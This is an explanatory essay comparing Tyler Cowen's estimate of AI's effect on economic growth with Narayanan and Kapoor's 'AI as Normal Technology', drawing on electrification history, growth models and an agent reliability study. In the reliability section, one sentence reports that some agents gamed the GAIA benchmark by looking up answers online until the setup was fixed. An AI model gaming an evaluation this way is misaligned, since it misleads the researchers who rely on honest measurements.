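# Tyler Cowen and "AI as Normal Technology" on the slow economic diffusion of AI

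## Capability timelines and economic timelines

The economist Tyler Cowen and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold that AI can become very capable quickly and still change the economy slowly. Cowen argued in early 2025, mainly on the blog Marginal Revolution, that AI would add about half a percentage point to annual economic growth. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet and expect its large economic effects to take decades.

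Cowen and "AI as Normal Technology" both rely on a distinction between two forecasts. A capability timeline forecasts when AI systems will be able to do given kinds of work. An economic timeline forecasts when AI will show up in output, productivity and jobs. By late 2026, capabilities were visibly ahead of economic effects. AI models had proved famous theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they often finished software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. Growth in the rich economies had not changed on a similar scale.

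### Growth in late 2026

US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces, grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). That is fast for a rich country, but growth varies a lot from quarter to quarter. The rate was 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025, according to Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026).

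AI also adds to GDP when a firm builds a data centre, whether or not the computers inside ever make anyone more productive. This spending is large. Using the government's first estimate, Wiseman (2026) reported in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* that investment in information processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4%.

Productivity growth is a better gauge. It is the yearly rise in output per hour worked (labour productivity) or per unit of all inputs combined (total factor productivity). US labour productivity outside farming rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). It has grown by an average of 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019 (Times of Oman, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026).

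Productivity growth has picked up by slightly more than the half percentage point that Cowen expects from AI. But the period of faster growth starts three years before the release of ChatGPT, so AI is unlikely to explain all of it. The measurements are also rough compared with an effect of this size. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of average productivity growth in the current business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2%, largely because it lowered its estimate of hours worked. That revision is two-fifths the size of the effect Cowen expects.

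### Percentage points and per cent

An extra half a percentage point of annual growth compounds, though it is easily confused with a one-off half per cent rise in output. Suppose an economy grows by 2% a year and AI raises that to 2.5%. After ten years the economy is about 5% larger than it would have been without AI. After thirty years it is about 16% larger, and the gap keeps widening for as long as the faster growth lasts. If AI instead raised output by a total of 5% over the first ten years and growth then returned to 2%, the gap would stay at 5%.

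Simone Lenzu, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, writes in Liberty Street Economics' *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026) that the critical long-run question about AI is whether it will bring a one-time increase in productive capacity or a lasting acceleration in its growth. Published estimates cover both outcomes.

A large gain in output can add little to annual growth if it is spread over many years. Timothy Taylor, on his blog Conversable Economist, reports an illustrative calculation by the economist Charles Jones. If AI replaced all cognitive labour, which in this example makes up half of the economy's inputs, GDP would rise by 19%. That would add about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth if spread over ten years, or about half a point, which is Cowen's figure, if spread over thirty-five.

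Jones uses bottlenecks to explain why the figure is only 19% when machines have taken over half the inputs. A bottleneck is the slowest necessary step in a process, and it limits the whole process however fast the other steps become. Software spending is about 2% of the US economy. If all software became free, firms would use more of it and output would rise somewhat, but firms would still need land, energy and physical goods, and people would still have to agree on what to do.

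Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do, so an AI that could replace all cognitive labour would meet most definitions. Some definitions are stricter. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss one that requires a single system to perform every economically valuable task, which, read literally, includes physical work such as plumbing.

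Three more terms describe how a capability reaches the economy. Deployment means making it available to users, whether or not they use it. Adoption means that a person, team or firm decides to use it. Diffusion is the wider social process by which use spreads and deepens, and it can require changes to organisations, norms and laws. A company can deploy a new model to a billion people in an afternoon. Electricity took decades to diffuse, and its history is the main precedent for the slow view of AI.

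### Electric motors in factories

Electricity is the standard example of a general-purpose technology, meaning one that most of the economy uses and that prompts further inventions. In 1990 Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, presented a short paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, to the American Economic Association. He used the history of the dynamo, or electric generator, to explain why computers had so far done little for productivity. David and Gavin Wright cover the economics in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003). *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reconstructs what happened on the factory floor from engineers' reports at the time.

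In a steam-powered factory, one central engine usually drove all the machines. It turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Owners built their factories on several floors around the engine, according to an account on the History News Network. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and if a shaft broke, a whole room of machines could stop.

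Thomas Edison began selling electric power from a central station in 1882, and electricity probably first drove factory machinery the next year. In early conversions, the owner replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept every shaft and belt. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, the new motors sat in the basement near the old engines, and one motor drove 1,200 looms. An owner might gain steadier speed or the use of a distant waterfall, but the factory worked as it had before. In plants that needed a lot of power, steam was often still cheaper. Around 1900, steam engines still provided about 80% of the power that drove machinery in American factories.

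The next arrangement was "group drive", in which several motors each turned a short shaft for a cluster of related machines. Many firms added these motors to the equipment they already had, and the system remained popular until the 1920s.

The big gains came with "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. Once the overhead shafts were gone, walls no longer had to bear their weight, and firms could put up light, single-storey buildings. They could also arrange machines in the order materials passed through them, so work moved through the plant faster and with less doubling back. A manager could rearrange one department without shutting down the rest.

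David and Wright attribute the delay mainly to the old factories, which were still serviceable. For most owners, it did not pay to scrap them for a better layout. Power was also expensive, and its price fell substantially only after about 1914, as large regional power stations replaced factories' own generators. Electricity's share of power in manufacturing then rose from just over half in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929.

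Productivity rose with electrification. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. This late rise explains the figure that Narayanan and Kapoor take from David, that the gains from electricity were missing from the productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central station.

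The 40 years reflect changes in the labor market as well as the time it took to learn to use motors. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s the real hourly wage in industry was 50 to 70% higher than a decade before. Employers became choosier and kept their workers longer. David and Wright attribute the productivity surge to the combination of these labor market changes and factory electrification, which had largely separate causes. They also find that latecomers could move faster. By 1930, Japan, which borrowed the technology from abroad, had electrified its factories more completely than the United States.

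### Computers and the Solow paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this mismatch the Solow paradox, or productivity paradox, and David's dynamo paper addressed it.

Part of the answer is that computers had spread less than it seemed. According to figures David and Wright cite, computing equipment supplied at most 1.5% of the services that American firms got from their durable equipment in 1979, and about 14% in 1990. They say computers had spread roughly as far by the late 1980s as electric power had in American factories at the start of the twentieth century, when electric motors were still turning the old shafts.

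The other part resembles the motor in the basement, because offices bought personal computers but few organisations redesigned the work itself. They started with the easiest uses, such as producing more and better-looking reports. Many of the new machines were mostly used to imitate the cheap terminals that staff had used to reach the company mainframe. The statistics also missed some benefits. For example, a round-the-clock telephone line for booking flights is a better service but isn't counted as more output.

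DeLong, an economic historian at Berkeley, recounts in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* that the productivity surge from computers came in the late 1990s, and he expects AI to take a similarly slow path. The surge then ended, and productivity growth averaged 1.5% from 2007 to 2019 in an economy full of computers and smartphones.

### What the precedents can show

Both cases show that a technology can be powerful and widely visible for decades while barely affecting the productivity figures. Measured productivity may even fall before it rises. Lenzu describes this pattern as a "productivity J-curve", in which firms spend heavily on data, integration and reorganisation before they get anything back. The early productivity figures for a technology that succeeds slowly can therefore look much like those for one that fails.

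The precedents are therefore a good reply to anyone who has already written AI off, but they are much weaker as a forecast. David and Wright argued that the dynamo's history made it too early to be disappointed in computers, but could not show whether or when a surge in productivity would come. The path of a technology depends on private decisions and public policies that nobody has yet made. The precedents are also a biased sample, because economists list general-purpose technologies by looking back at the ones that succeeded, which leaves out any invention that failed to raise productivity for 40 years and then kept failing.

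Even the surges are hard to see over a longer span. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, through electrification, the combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet, and Jones notes that none of them seems to have changed the long-run rate. This record doesn't settle whether AI will change it, because nobody knows how the economy would have grown without those inventions. Taylor suggests that it may have taken all of them just to keep growth at 2%.

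The dispute over AI timelines is largely about whether AI's modest economic effect so far counts against AGI being near. Someone who judged the electric motor in 1900 by the output of American factories would have badly underrated it, and the same could be true of AI now. But engineers and managers had to redesign factories to make good use of the motor. An AGI could, by definition, do most of that work itself, so the wait might be much shorter and the early signs stronger. Today's growth figures are evidence about AGI only to the extent that we would expect different figures if it were two years away rather than twenty.

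## Tyler Cowen's estimate of half a percentage point

Cowen has barely changed his estimate in three years. In an August 2023 Bloomberg column, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The economic impact of AI*, he guessed that advanced AI would add between a quarter and half a percentage point to annual US growth. In a 2024 conference interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he put it at about half a point. He explained his reasons in a February 2025 blog post, *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, where he called the figure "very much a guess". In a keynote in New York on 21 May 2026, he still expected AI to lift growth from 2% to 2.5%, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*.

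AI models improved enormously between the first of these statements and the last, and Cowen knew it. In April 2025 he wrote on Marginal Revolution that he considered OpenAI's new o3 model to be AGI. His definition is looser than most, since o3 could not do most people's jobs, but the post shows that his growth estimate depends little on doubts about the technology. He told Patel that he trusts AI experts on what the models will be able to do, and people who study the spread of technologies on how long the effects will take.

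Half a point is easy to miss in any one year, but an economy that grows by 2% a year doubles in 35 years and one that grows by 2.5% doubles in 28. In the 2023 column, Cowen applied the two rates to US income per person, then about $80,000. After 50 years it would be almost $215,000 at the lower rate and almost $275,000 at the higher one. He also thinks the faster rate would keep the US national debt of $39 trillion manageable.

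### Slow sectors and Baumol's cost disease

Cowen thinks government, health care, education and nonprofits, which make up much of the economy, will be slow to use AI or will use it badly. In the Patel interview he added up some guessed figures and got half of US GDP, and in 2026 he said 40 to 50%. The categories overlap (a state university is both government and education), so the true share may be lower. He wrote that he would convince an AI developer of the problem by having them sit in on a meeting of a university's Faculty Senate.

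These sectors also tend to take up a growing share of the economy, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. A string quartet takes the same four players and half hour to perform as it did two centuries ago. But musicians' pay has to keep up with what they could earn in industries where productivity is rising, so concerts get more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people keep going to about as many concerts, more of their spending goes to a sector where productivity hardly grows, which lowers overall economic growth.

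A product's share of output can also stay small because its price falls very fast. Computers are everywhere, but information technology still accounts for only a few per cent of US output, according to Charles Jones's lecture slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). The fall in prices has largely cancelled out the rise in use.

Slow growth in half the economy would not by itself reduce explosive growth to Cowen's half a percentage point. If that half gains nothing from AI, the other half has to grow only one point faster to add half a point overall, which would be a modest gain for software, finance and manufacturing. If growth in the fast half jumped from 2% to 20% while the slow half, including universities, stayed at 2%, the whole economy would at first grow by 11%. So Cowen's estimate also requires the fast sectors to shrink as a share of spending or run into limits of their own.

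Patel objected that cost disease depends on a shortage of workers, and that AI could supply a barbershop with a thousand times as many. Cowen answered that cost disease is one case of a more general problem. When one input becomes plentiful, shortages of the others matter more, and each extra unit of the plentiful one is worth less.

### Human bottlenecks and the O-ring model

Drug development is his main example. If AI produced good ideas for drugs ten times as fast, companies would still have to test them in people and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would still have to approve them, so the number of new drugs might rise very little. Cowen told Patel that a drug that might have taken 20 years could instead take ten, which is an immense gain over time but hardly feels like a revolution. In 2023 he suggested that delays might get worse, because many new hypotheses could overload the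 clinical trial system.

That example is slightly oversimplified, because AI could also help companies choose better drug candidates, so that the same number of trials would yield more approved drugs. But regulation is only one of the many bottlenecks he lists. Others include energy, slow adopters, workers who hate AI, and voters who don't want the world they grew up in to change. He points out that much of sub-Saharan Africa lacks reliable clean water, although the intelligence needed to provide it is not scarce. By July 2025 he was telling *The Economist* that as AI gets stronger, the weaknesses of everything else become tighter constraints, in remarks quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025).

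Cowen's more extreme version of this argument uses the O-ring model, which the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993. The name comes from the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the model, the value of a piece of work depends on the qualities of all its steps multiplied together.

Suppose a job has ten steps. AI does nine of them and gets each right 99% of the time, while a person does the tenth and gets it right 80% of the time. The chance that the whole job succeeds is 0.99 to the ninth power times 0.8, or about 0.73. If the AI becomes perfect at its nine steps, the chance rises only to 0.80. Training the person to get the last step right 90% of the time would raise it slightly more, to about 0.82, even if the AI stayed at 99%.

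Cowen's wording is stricter than Kremer's model. He describes settings where the worst performer alone sets the overall level, like a basketball team whose opponents keep attacking its weakest defender. Under that rule, the job above scores 0.80 both before and after the AI improves. Few jobs are quite like this, because colleagues can usually check a weak step or work around it.

The result also depends on the AI already being very reliable. If it got each of its nine steps right only 90% of the time, the whole job would succeed about 31% of the time, and perfecting the AI would raise that to 80%. The O-ring model therefore implies large gains while AI is unreliable and small gains once it is reliable, as long as the person keeps the tenth step.

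Cowen adds that people with higher IQs earn only modestly more, which suggests that extra intelligence doesn't dramatically raise productivity. He concedes that this pattern might not hold for machines far more intelligent than people. For those machines he relies again on the O-ring model, except for specialised calculations that don't require the machine to work with people.

### Past growth and market prices

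Cowen also cites the long record of growth near 2% a year. He doesn't claim to know why growth has been so steady, but he argues that anyone who can't explain the pattern should not be confident in a forecast that departs from it.

Cowen's own figures show that growth has sped up before, though. In the 2023 column he put British growth at about 0.6% a year between 1760 and 1780 and about 2.4% between 1831 and 1873, so the rate took roughly a century to quadruple. Patel raised the faster case of China, which grew about 10% a year for decades. Cowen replied that China had started from an income of about $200 a head. A poor country can copy technologies and methods that already exist elsewhere, but the United States has no richer country to copy. The historical record gives good reason to doubt a sudden jump to 20% growth, but much less reason to doubt a gradual rise to 4%.

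His remaining argument is about financial markets. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so a coming boom should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. Traders know about AI, and in the Patel interview Cowen said real interest rates and stock prices looked "startlingly normal". He was still making a version of this argument in September 2026, when he challenged people who worry about AI risk to invest based on their predictions.

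The best reply to Cowen's challenge is that markets have already underestimated AI. Yglesias (2026), responding to Cowen in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, wrote that the investment advice he had received from people worried about AI safety was mostly bullish. Such advice, which included buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, paid off well. If earlier prices had fully reflected how far AI would go, it would have earned him only ordinary returns. Mistakes in interest rates may last even longer. A trader who expects a boom in ten years can bet against long-term bonds, but may lose money for years before other traders agree.

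Nvidia's success makes normal-looking prices weak evidence that no large change is coming. It doesn't show that the whole economy will grow faster, since a chipmaker can profit from data centres that do little for anyone else's productivity.

None of Cowen's arguments leads specifically to an estimate of half a percentage point. Patel had asked him why AI would not bring growth of 20% or more, and his answers give good reasons to doubt that it will, but little reason to prefer half a point to one point or two. Cowen also doesn't think standard growth models could settle the matter. He compares AI to Star Trek technology that has landed in the backyard, and says these models can't reliably predict how long people will take to fit it in with everything else they do.

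### Jones's weak-link model

Jones has tried to model the same bottlenecks. In the paper *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he notes that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. An economist still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can invert it almost instantly.

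In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) treat production as a large set of tasks, all of them essential. The key number in their model is the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. They set it well below one, so even an infinite amount of some tasks leaves total output finite.

With two tasks and σ equal to one half, the model reduces to a simple equation, which Jones uses in his article for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, available in Chinese as *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026). If E is the amount of the task that is easy to automate and H the amount of the hard one, output Y is given by

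1/Y = 1/E + 1/H.

If machines make E infinite, the first term on the right becomes zero and output equals H. More generally, if the easy tasks start as a share s of the economy, making them unlimited multiplies output by 1/(1 − s). Software is 2% of the economy, so making it free and unlimited would raise output by only about 2%.

The answer depends heavily on σ. For other values of σ below one, the multiplier is 1/(1 − s) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ). If machines replace half of the economy's inputs, output doubles when σ is 0.5 but rises by only 19% when σ is 0.2. The second result matches Jones's figure for replacing all cognitive labour.

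The multiplier 1/(1 − s) also follows from a simpler case, which illustrates what Cowen's half point would require but is not a forecast. Suppose the economy needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, machines take over a share s of the work at negligible cost, and the workers they replace move to the remaining tasks. The same workforce now has only 1 − s of the work to do, so it can produce 1/(1 − s) times as much. The table spreads the gain over 40 years.

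| Share of work automated | Output multiplied by | Added growth per year over 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 1.25 | 0.56% |
| Half | 2 | 1.7% |
| Nine tenths | 10 | 5.9% |
| Ninety-nine hundredths | 100 | 12.2% |

On these assumptions, half a point a year for 40 years corresponds to automating about 18% of today's work. Someone who expects AI to automate 90% of it in that time should expect AI to add more than ten times as much to annual growth, even though the bottlenecks work the same way. The last few per cent matter most, because going from 90% to 99% would multiply output by ten again. Moving people into the remaining jobs would be much harder in practice than this calculation assumes, so the larger figures are on the high side.

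Jones and Tonetti based their simulations on US history. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate which tasks firms had automated in each period, a step they call a "heroic measurement". By their calculation, if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, productivity growth in American private business would have been 87% lower through 2023. Better machines for already automated tasks would have added little, because the tasks that people still did would have limited growth.

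Jones and Tonetti then ran two simulations of the future. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern of automation, and growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. Cowen is more optimistic and expects that rate decades earlier. In the second, the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, and income becomes infinite around 2060, which is best read as a sign that the model has broken down. Growth explodes only after machines take over the last weak links. They warn that their numbers are preliminary.

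AI researchers tend to find such results absurdly low. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, uses the paper's estimate that output would be 4% higher by 2040 as an example, and attributes the disagreement mainly to how seriously each side takes weak links. After Jones finished his article, the AI company Anthropic approached him about a job, and on 30 June 2026 he began a leave from Stanford to work there.

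Cowen and Jones agree more about bottlenecks than about growth theory. Cowen told Patel that Jones's earlier growth model, in which population is the main input, relies far too much on a single factor. But he still cited Jones as an expert who was not predicting extremely rapid growth.

### Comparison with other forecasts

Published forecasts of AI's effect are hard to compare because they measure different things. Cowen's half point counts only the growth that AI adds. Many AI executives talk about total growth, which includes the 2% or so that the US economy would probably grow anyway. Academic economists often estimate how much AI adds to total factor productivity (TFP). Higher TFP encourages firms to invest, so by a common rule of thumb each extra point of TFP growth eventually adds about one and a half points to GDP growth. The last column of the table uses that rule and a baseline of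 2% growth to put the forecasts on a rough common scale.

| Forecast | Figure as published | Rough addition to annual GDP growth |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Under 0.1 point of added TFP growth | 0.1 point |
| OECD economists | 0.25 to 0.6 points of added TFP growth | 0.4 to 0.9 points |
| Anthropic, "modest" | 2.4% total growth | 0.4 points |
| Cowen | 0.5 points of added growth | 0.5 points |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7 points of added TFP growth | 1 point |
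| Moll and Imas | 4–5% total growth | 2 to 3 points |
| Anthropic, "substantial" | 5.4% total growth | 3.4 points |
| Amodei | 10–15% total growth | 8 to 13 points |
| Anthropic, "extreme" | 15.4% total growth | 13.4 points |

The lowest figure comes from Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2024. As Liang (2026) explains in *谁想体验一把集体失业？*, he multiplied the share of tasks that AI would affect by the average cost saving on those tasks, and concluded that AI would raise TFP by a total of at most 0.66% over ten years. This method counts savings on existing work but leaves out new products and faster research. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of the data he chose and got a figure several times higher. The OECD economists' 2024 estimate falls between the two. Cowen's guess is well within the range of the academic estimates, though most of those date from before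 AI systems could do a day's work on their own.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI capabilities are exploding but think double-digit growth in the next 10 to 15 years is extremely unlikely. They call growth of 4–5% a much more reasonable baseline, but add that they are "not making a forecast". They point out that at 4.7% a year, Americans would be twice as rich in 15 years. Their reasons overlap with Cowen's, since they too expect people to keep spending heavily on things that AI can't fully automate. But their baseline implies four to six times as much added growth as his estimate, even though they are arguing the sceptical side.

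Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI could push growth to 10–15% a year. The company's economists, including Jones, published a wider range in 2026. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) lists their three scenarios and notes that the extreme one comes with 12% unemployment. In that scenario, GDP is 32.4% higher by 2030 than it would have been without AI, according to Tabarrok's *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (2026). The scenario's growth rate of 15.4% must be reached only near the end, because three years at that rate would produce a larger gap. The modest scenario's growth rate, 2.4%, is almost exactly what Cowen forecasts.

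Moll has bet on his view. Under the terms of *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he will pay the philosopher William MacAskill $40,000 if US GDP per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year, at any point up to the end of 2033. Otherwise MacAskill will pay him $10,000. At those odds the bet favours MacAskill only if the chance of such growth is above 20%. A win for Moll would be little evidence about Cowen's estimate, because Moll would win even if growth reached 8% a year, more than three times the rate Cowen expects.

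## Narayanan and Kapoor's account of how AI spreads

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor say they see a transformation over decades as the median outcome. They attach no probabilities to it and give no growth figure to compare with the forecasts above. Calling AI "normal" means that its effects depend on how people build it into their work and institutions. Those effects can still be large, since Narayanan and Kapoor also count electricity as a normal technology.

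Such a transformation could still produce much faster growth than Cowen expects. For example, if AI doubled output over 20 years, it would add about 3.5 percentage points to annual growth. In a follow-up post, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) place their expectations about jobs toward the aggressive end of economists' predictions.

### Four stages

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from research to economic change into four stages. Researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, people start to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. The last two stages make up diffusion. The table follows Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide deck for a World Bank talk.

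| Stage | Example | Main limits on speed | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Researchers crowding into popular ideas | Benchmarks |
| Products | AI code editors | Unreliability, final work to make a product usable | Uplift studies |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Learning, safety concerns | Surveys of use |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | Reorganising firms, changing laws and norms | Economic indicators |

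A benchmark is a standard set of test problems, while an uplift study compares how well professionals work with and without a tool. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote the essay, uplift studies generally found modest benefits, and the tools mostly helped professionals rather than replacing them.

The limits on methods matter least to their argument. They point out that AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and they draw on an analysis of over a billion citations, which found that new ideas have a harder time gaining attention in crowded fields. AI capabilities have nonetheless risen very quickly since those decades.

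Building products takes a lot of work that better models don't eliminate. Social media companies use general machine-learning models to recommend posts, but the systems around those models can have about a million lines of code.

Adaptation is the slowest stage. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a keynote to machine-learning researchers, uses software as its example because programmers adopted AI agents early. Narayanan divided their work into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product they can take responsibility for. AI speeds up the coding, which he estimated at perhaps a third of the work. By Jones's formula, if that third took no time, output per engineer would rise by at most 50%.

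A larger gain might require changing the software industry, much as factories were redesigned around electric motors. If agents could write huge, dependable programs cheaply, firms might make their own software for each team instead of buying products designed for millions of users. Narayanan called this speculation. He thinks such adaptation takes decades and has barely begun, even in software.

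Some organisations may not adapt even when the benefits are obvious. American air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology. In law, AI makes it easier to file lawsuits, which creates more work for opposing lawyers without necessarily producing better justice.

### Why test results can mislead

OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions. Recalling legal knowledge helps on the exam, and language models are well suited to it. A legal filing is much harder to grade because good lawyers disagree about strategy. Narayanan and Kapoor think the tasks that would change a profession most are often the hardest to test.

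Narayanan and Kapoor find the same problem in forecasts of AGI. Forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a 95% chance that machines would reach "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. But the question defined parity by performance on exam problems in mathematics, physics and computer science, so even a correct forecast would be little help in predicting when AI could do most jobs.

This objection is weaker now that AI can finish day-long software tasks, which are much closer to real work than exams are. But these tasks still leave out the parts of the job that involve customers and responsibility for the finished product.

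A test can mislead even when it uses data from real patients. Epic, which sells medical records software, developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which in past records often meant the doctor had already spotted the sepsis. The tool was therefore relying partly on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict, and that information was missing when a hospital needed an early warning.

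Narayanan and Kapoor accept that better auditing could catch such mistakes, but the case explains why hospitals and regulators want evidence from actual use before they trust a new system. Narayanan and Kapoor also found that most of about 50 uses of predictive software to make decisions about individuals, such as those based on whether a defendant might reoffend, still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

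### Learning outside the laboratory

The program AlphaZero took only a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software could drive in harder conditions and collect more useful data, but that process took more than two decades. Unlike AlphaZero's losses, a car's mistakes can kill people, so developers could expand their road tests only gradually.

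Many office tasks fall between these extremes. An agent that books the wrong flight doesn't endanger anyone, but a firm can't let it make thousands of bad bookings to learn. Writing software is easier to learn than most work, because an agent can run its code, see what breaks and try again.

Firms also rely on tacit knowledge, which employees have but nobody has written down. An experienced manager may know which customer will accept a late delivery and which exception the finance department will approve. An AI system may have to learn such things separately in each company, and privacy rules or fear of competitors may keep companies from sharing what their systems learn. To gain new knowledge about medicine or economic policy, AI may need experiments on people, which societies have good reasons to restrict.

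These examples are evidence of a delay, but they don't show that every industry needs decades to adopt AI. Human drivers each have to learn from the beginning, but once a company has working driving software, it can install the same version in many cars, so most of the slow learning happens only once.

### Reliability of AI agents

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured one reason capable models can make poor products. The Princeton team, which includes Narayanan, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released over about two years. They ran the models as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using software tools.

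The team used 165 general research tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks from another, τ-bench. They left out 24 other airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. They also fixed their GAIA setup because some agents had been looking up the answers online.

Two agents with 70% accuracy can be very different. One always succeeds on 70% of the tasks and always fails on the rest, so a firm can give it only the tasks it does well. The other has a 30% chance of failing on any task, so someone has to check all of its work.

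To tell these apart, the team ran each task five times. If p is the share of runs that succeed, the consistency score for that task is

(2p − 1)².

An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Four successes in five runs give a score of only 0.36. Over many runs, the two agents with 70% accuracy would score 1 and 0.16.

The researchers also made tools fail, reworded instructions and asked the agents how confident they were in their answers. Overall reliability is the average of three scores: consistency, robustness to the tool failures and rewording, and predictability, which measures how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. They reported safety separately so that a good average could not hide rare but serious harm.

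Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that accuracy ranged from about 17% to 80% across the models, but overall reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability improved moderately over time on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the general research tasks. Most agents recovered well when a tool failed, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded a request.

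The overall score makes reliability look more separate from accuracy than it is. The six most accurate agents were also the six most reliable. An agent that always claimed complete confidence would get a predictability score equal to its accuracy, and differences in predictability explain about three quarters of the reliability gap between the best and worst agents. Consistency scores are better evidence for slow progress. They don't directly reward accuracy, and they ranged only from 0.69 to 0.84.

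Two benchmarks cover a small part of real work, and the team used only one set of supporting software for each. The newest models they tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the results don't cover models released in the second half of 2026.

How reliable an agent has to be depends on what happens when it fails. A programmer can reject bad code from an assistant, which helps explain why coding tools spread despite their mistakes. In *New Paper*, a blog post about an early draft of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggested that agents doing high-stakes work unattended would need to be right 99.9% to 99.999% of the time before unpredictable failures stopped mattering.

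They also listed ways they could be wrong. A straight line through the draft's results would have reached perfect reliability in three years, but they rejected that projection because they expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. That guess is reasonable, but the study doesn't test it.

### Would a breakthrough change the forecast?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's economic effects would be slow even if progress in AI methods became arbitrarily fast. They therefore treat when AI gains a capability as a separate question from when that capability affects the economy.

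Interest in "AI as Normal Technology" rose after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor told these new readers that they might have misunderstood the thesis, even though saying so worked against their own popularity. Neither a weak model nor a breakthrough, they argued, should change how sympathetic anyone is to it.

The rule is convincing for the adaptation stage, because a new model can't change a hospital's legal liability or get two departments to merge. It is much less convincing for products. Reliability depends partly on the models, so a breakthrough that made agents dependable would remove one of the limits in Narayanan and Kapoor's own account, as would a system that could learn a company's unwritten practices in its first week. Either advance should shorten an economic timeline, even if many other delays remained.

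Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis "almost tautological", because its core claim is that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, rather than when researchers develop it. Hardly any economic data could contradict that. Their forecast that AI will take decades to spread is a much stronger claim, and a dramatic change in output or employment within a few years would count heavily against it.

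Narayanan and Kapoor want to watch for the point at which capability stops being the obvious obstacle. In 2025 they planned to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a system for testing agents, into an early warning of when agents become capable enough to transform particular fields. Their claims about outside barriers would then face a much harder test, because large effects soon afterward would mean the barriers were weaker than they thought.

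That is a fair test, but without a growth figure it is unclear what counts as too quick. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. If they are wrong, they expect to be entirely wrong rather than slightly wrong.

### AGI as a moving target

Narayanan and Kapoor have another reason to doubt that the economy will change suddenly when AGI arrives. If AGI means one system that can do every economically valuable task, it keeps receding, because the list of valuable tasks changes. When machines take over a task, its price falls, and people move to work that machines can't yet do, including work that didn't exist before. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many future jobs to consist of directing and overseeing AI systems.

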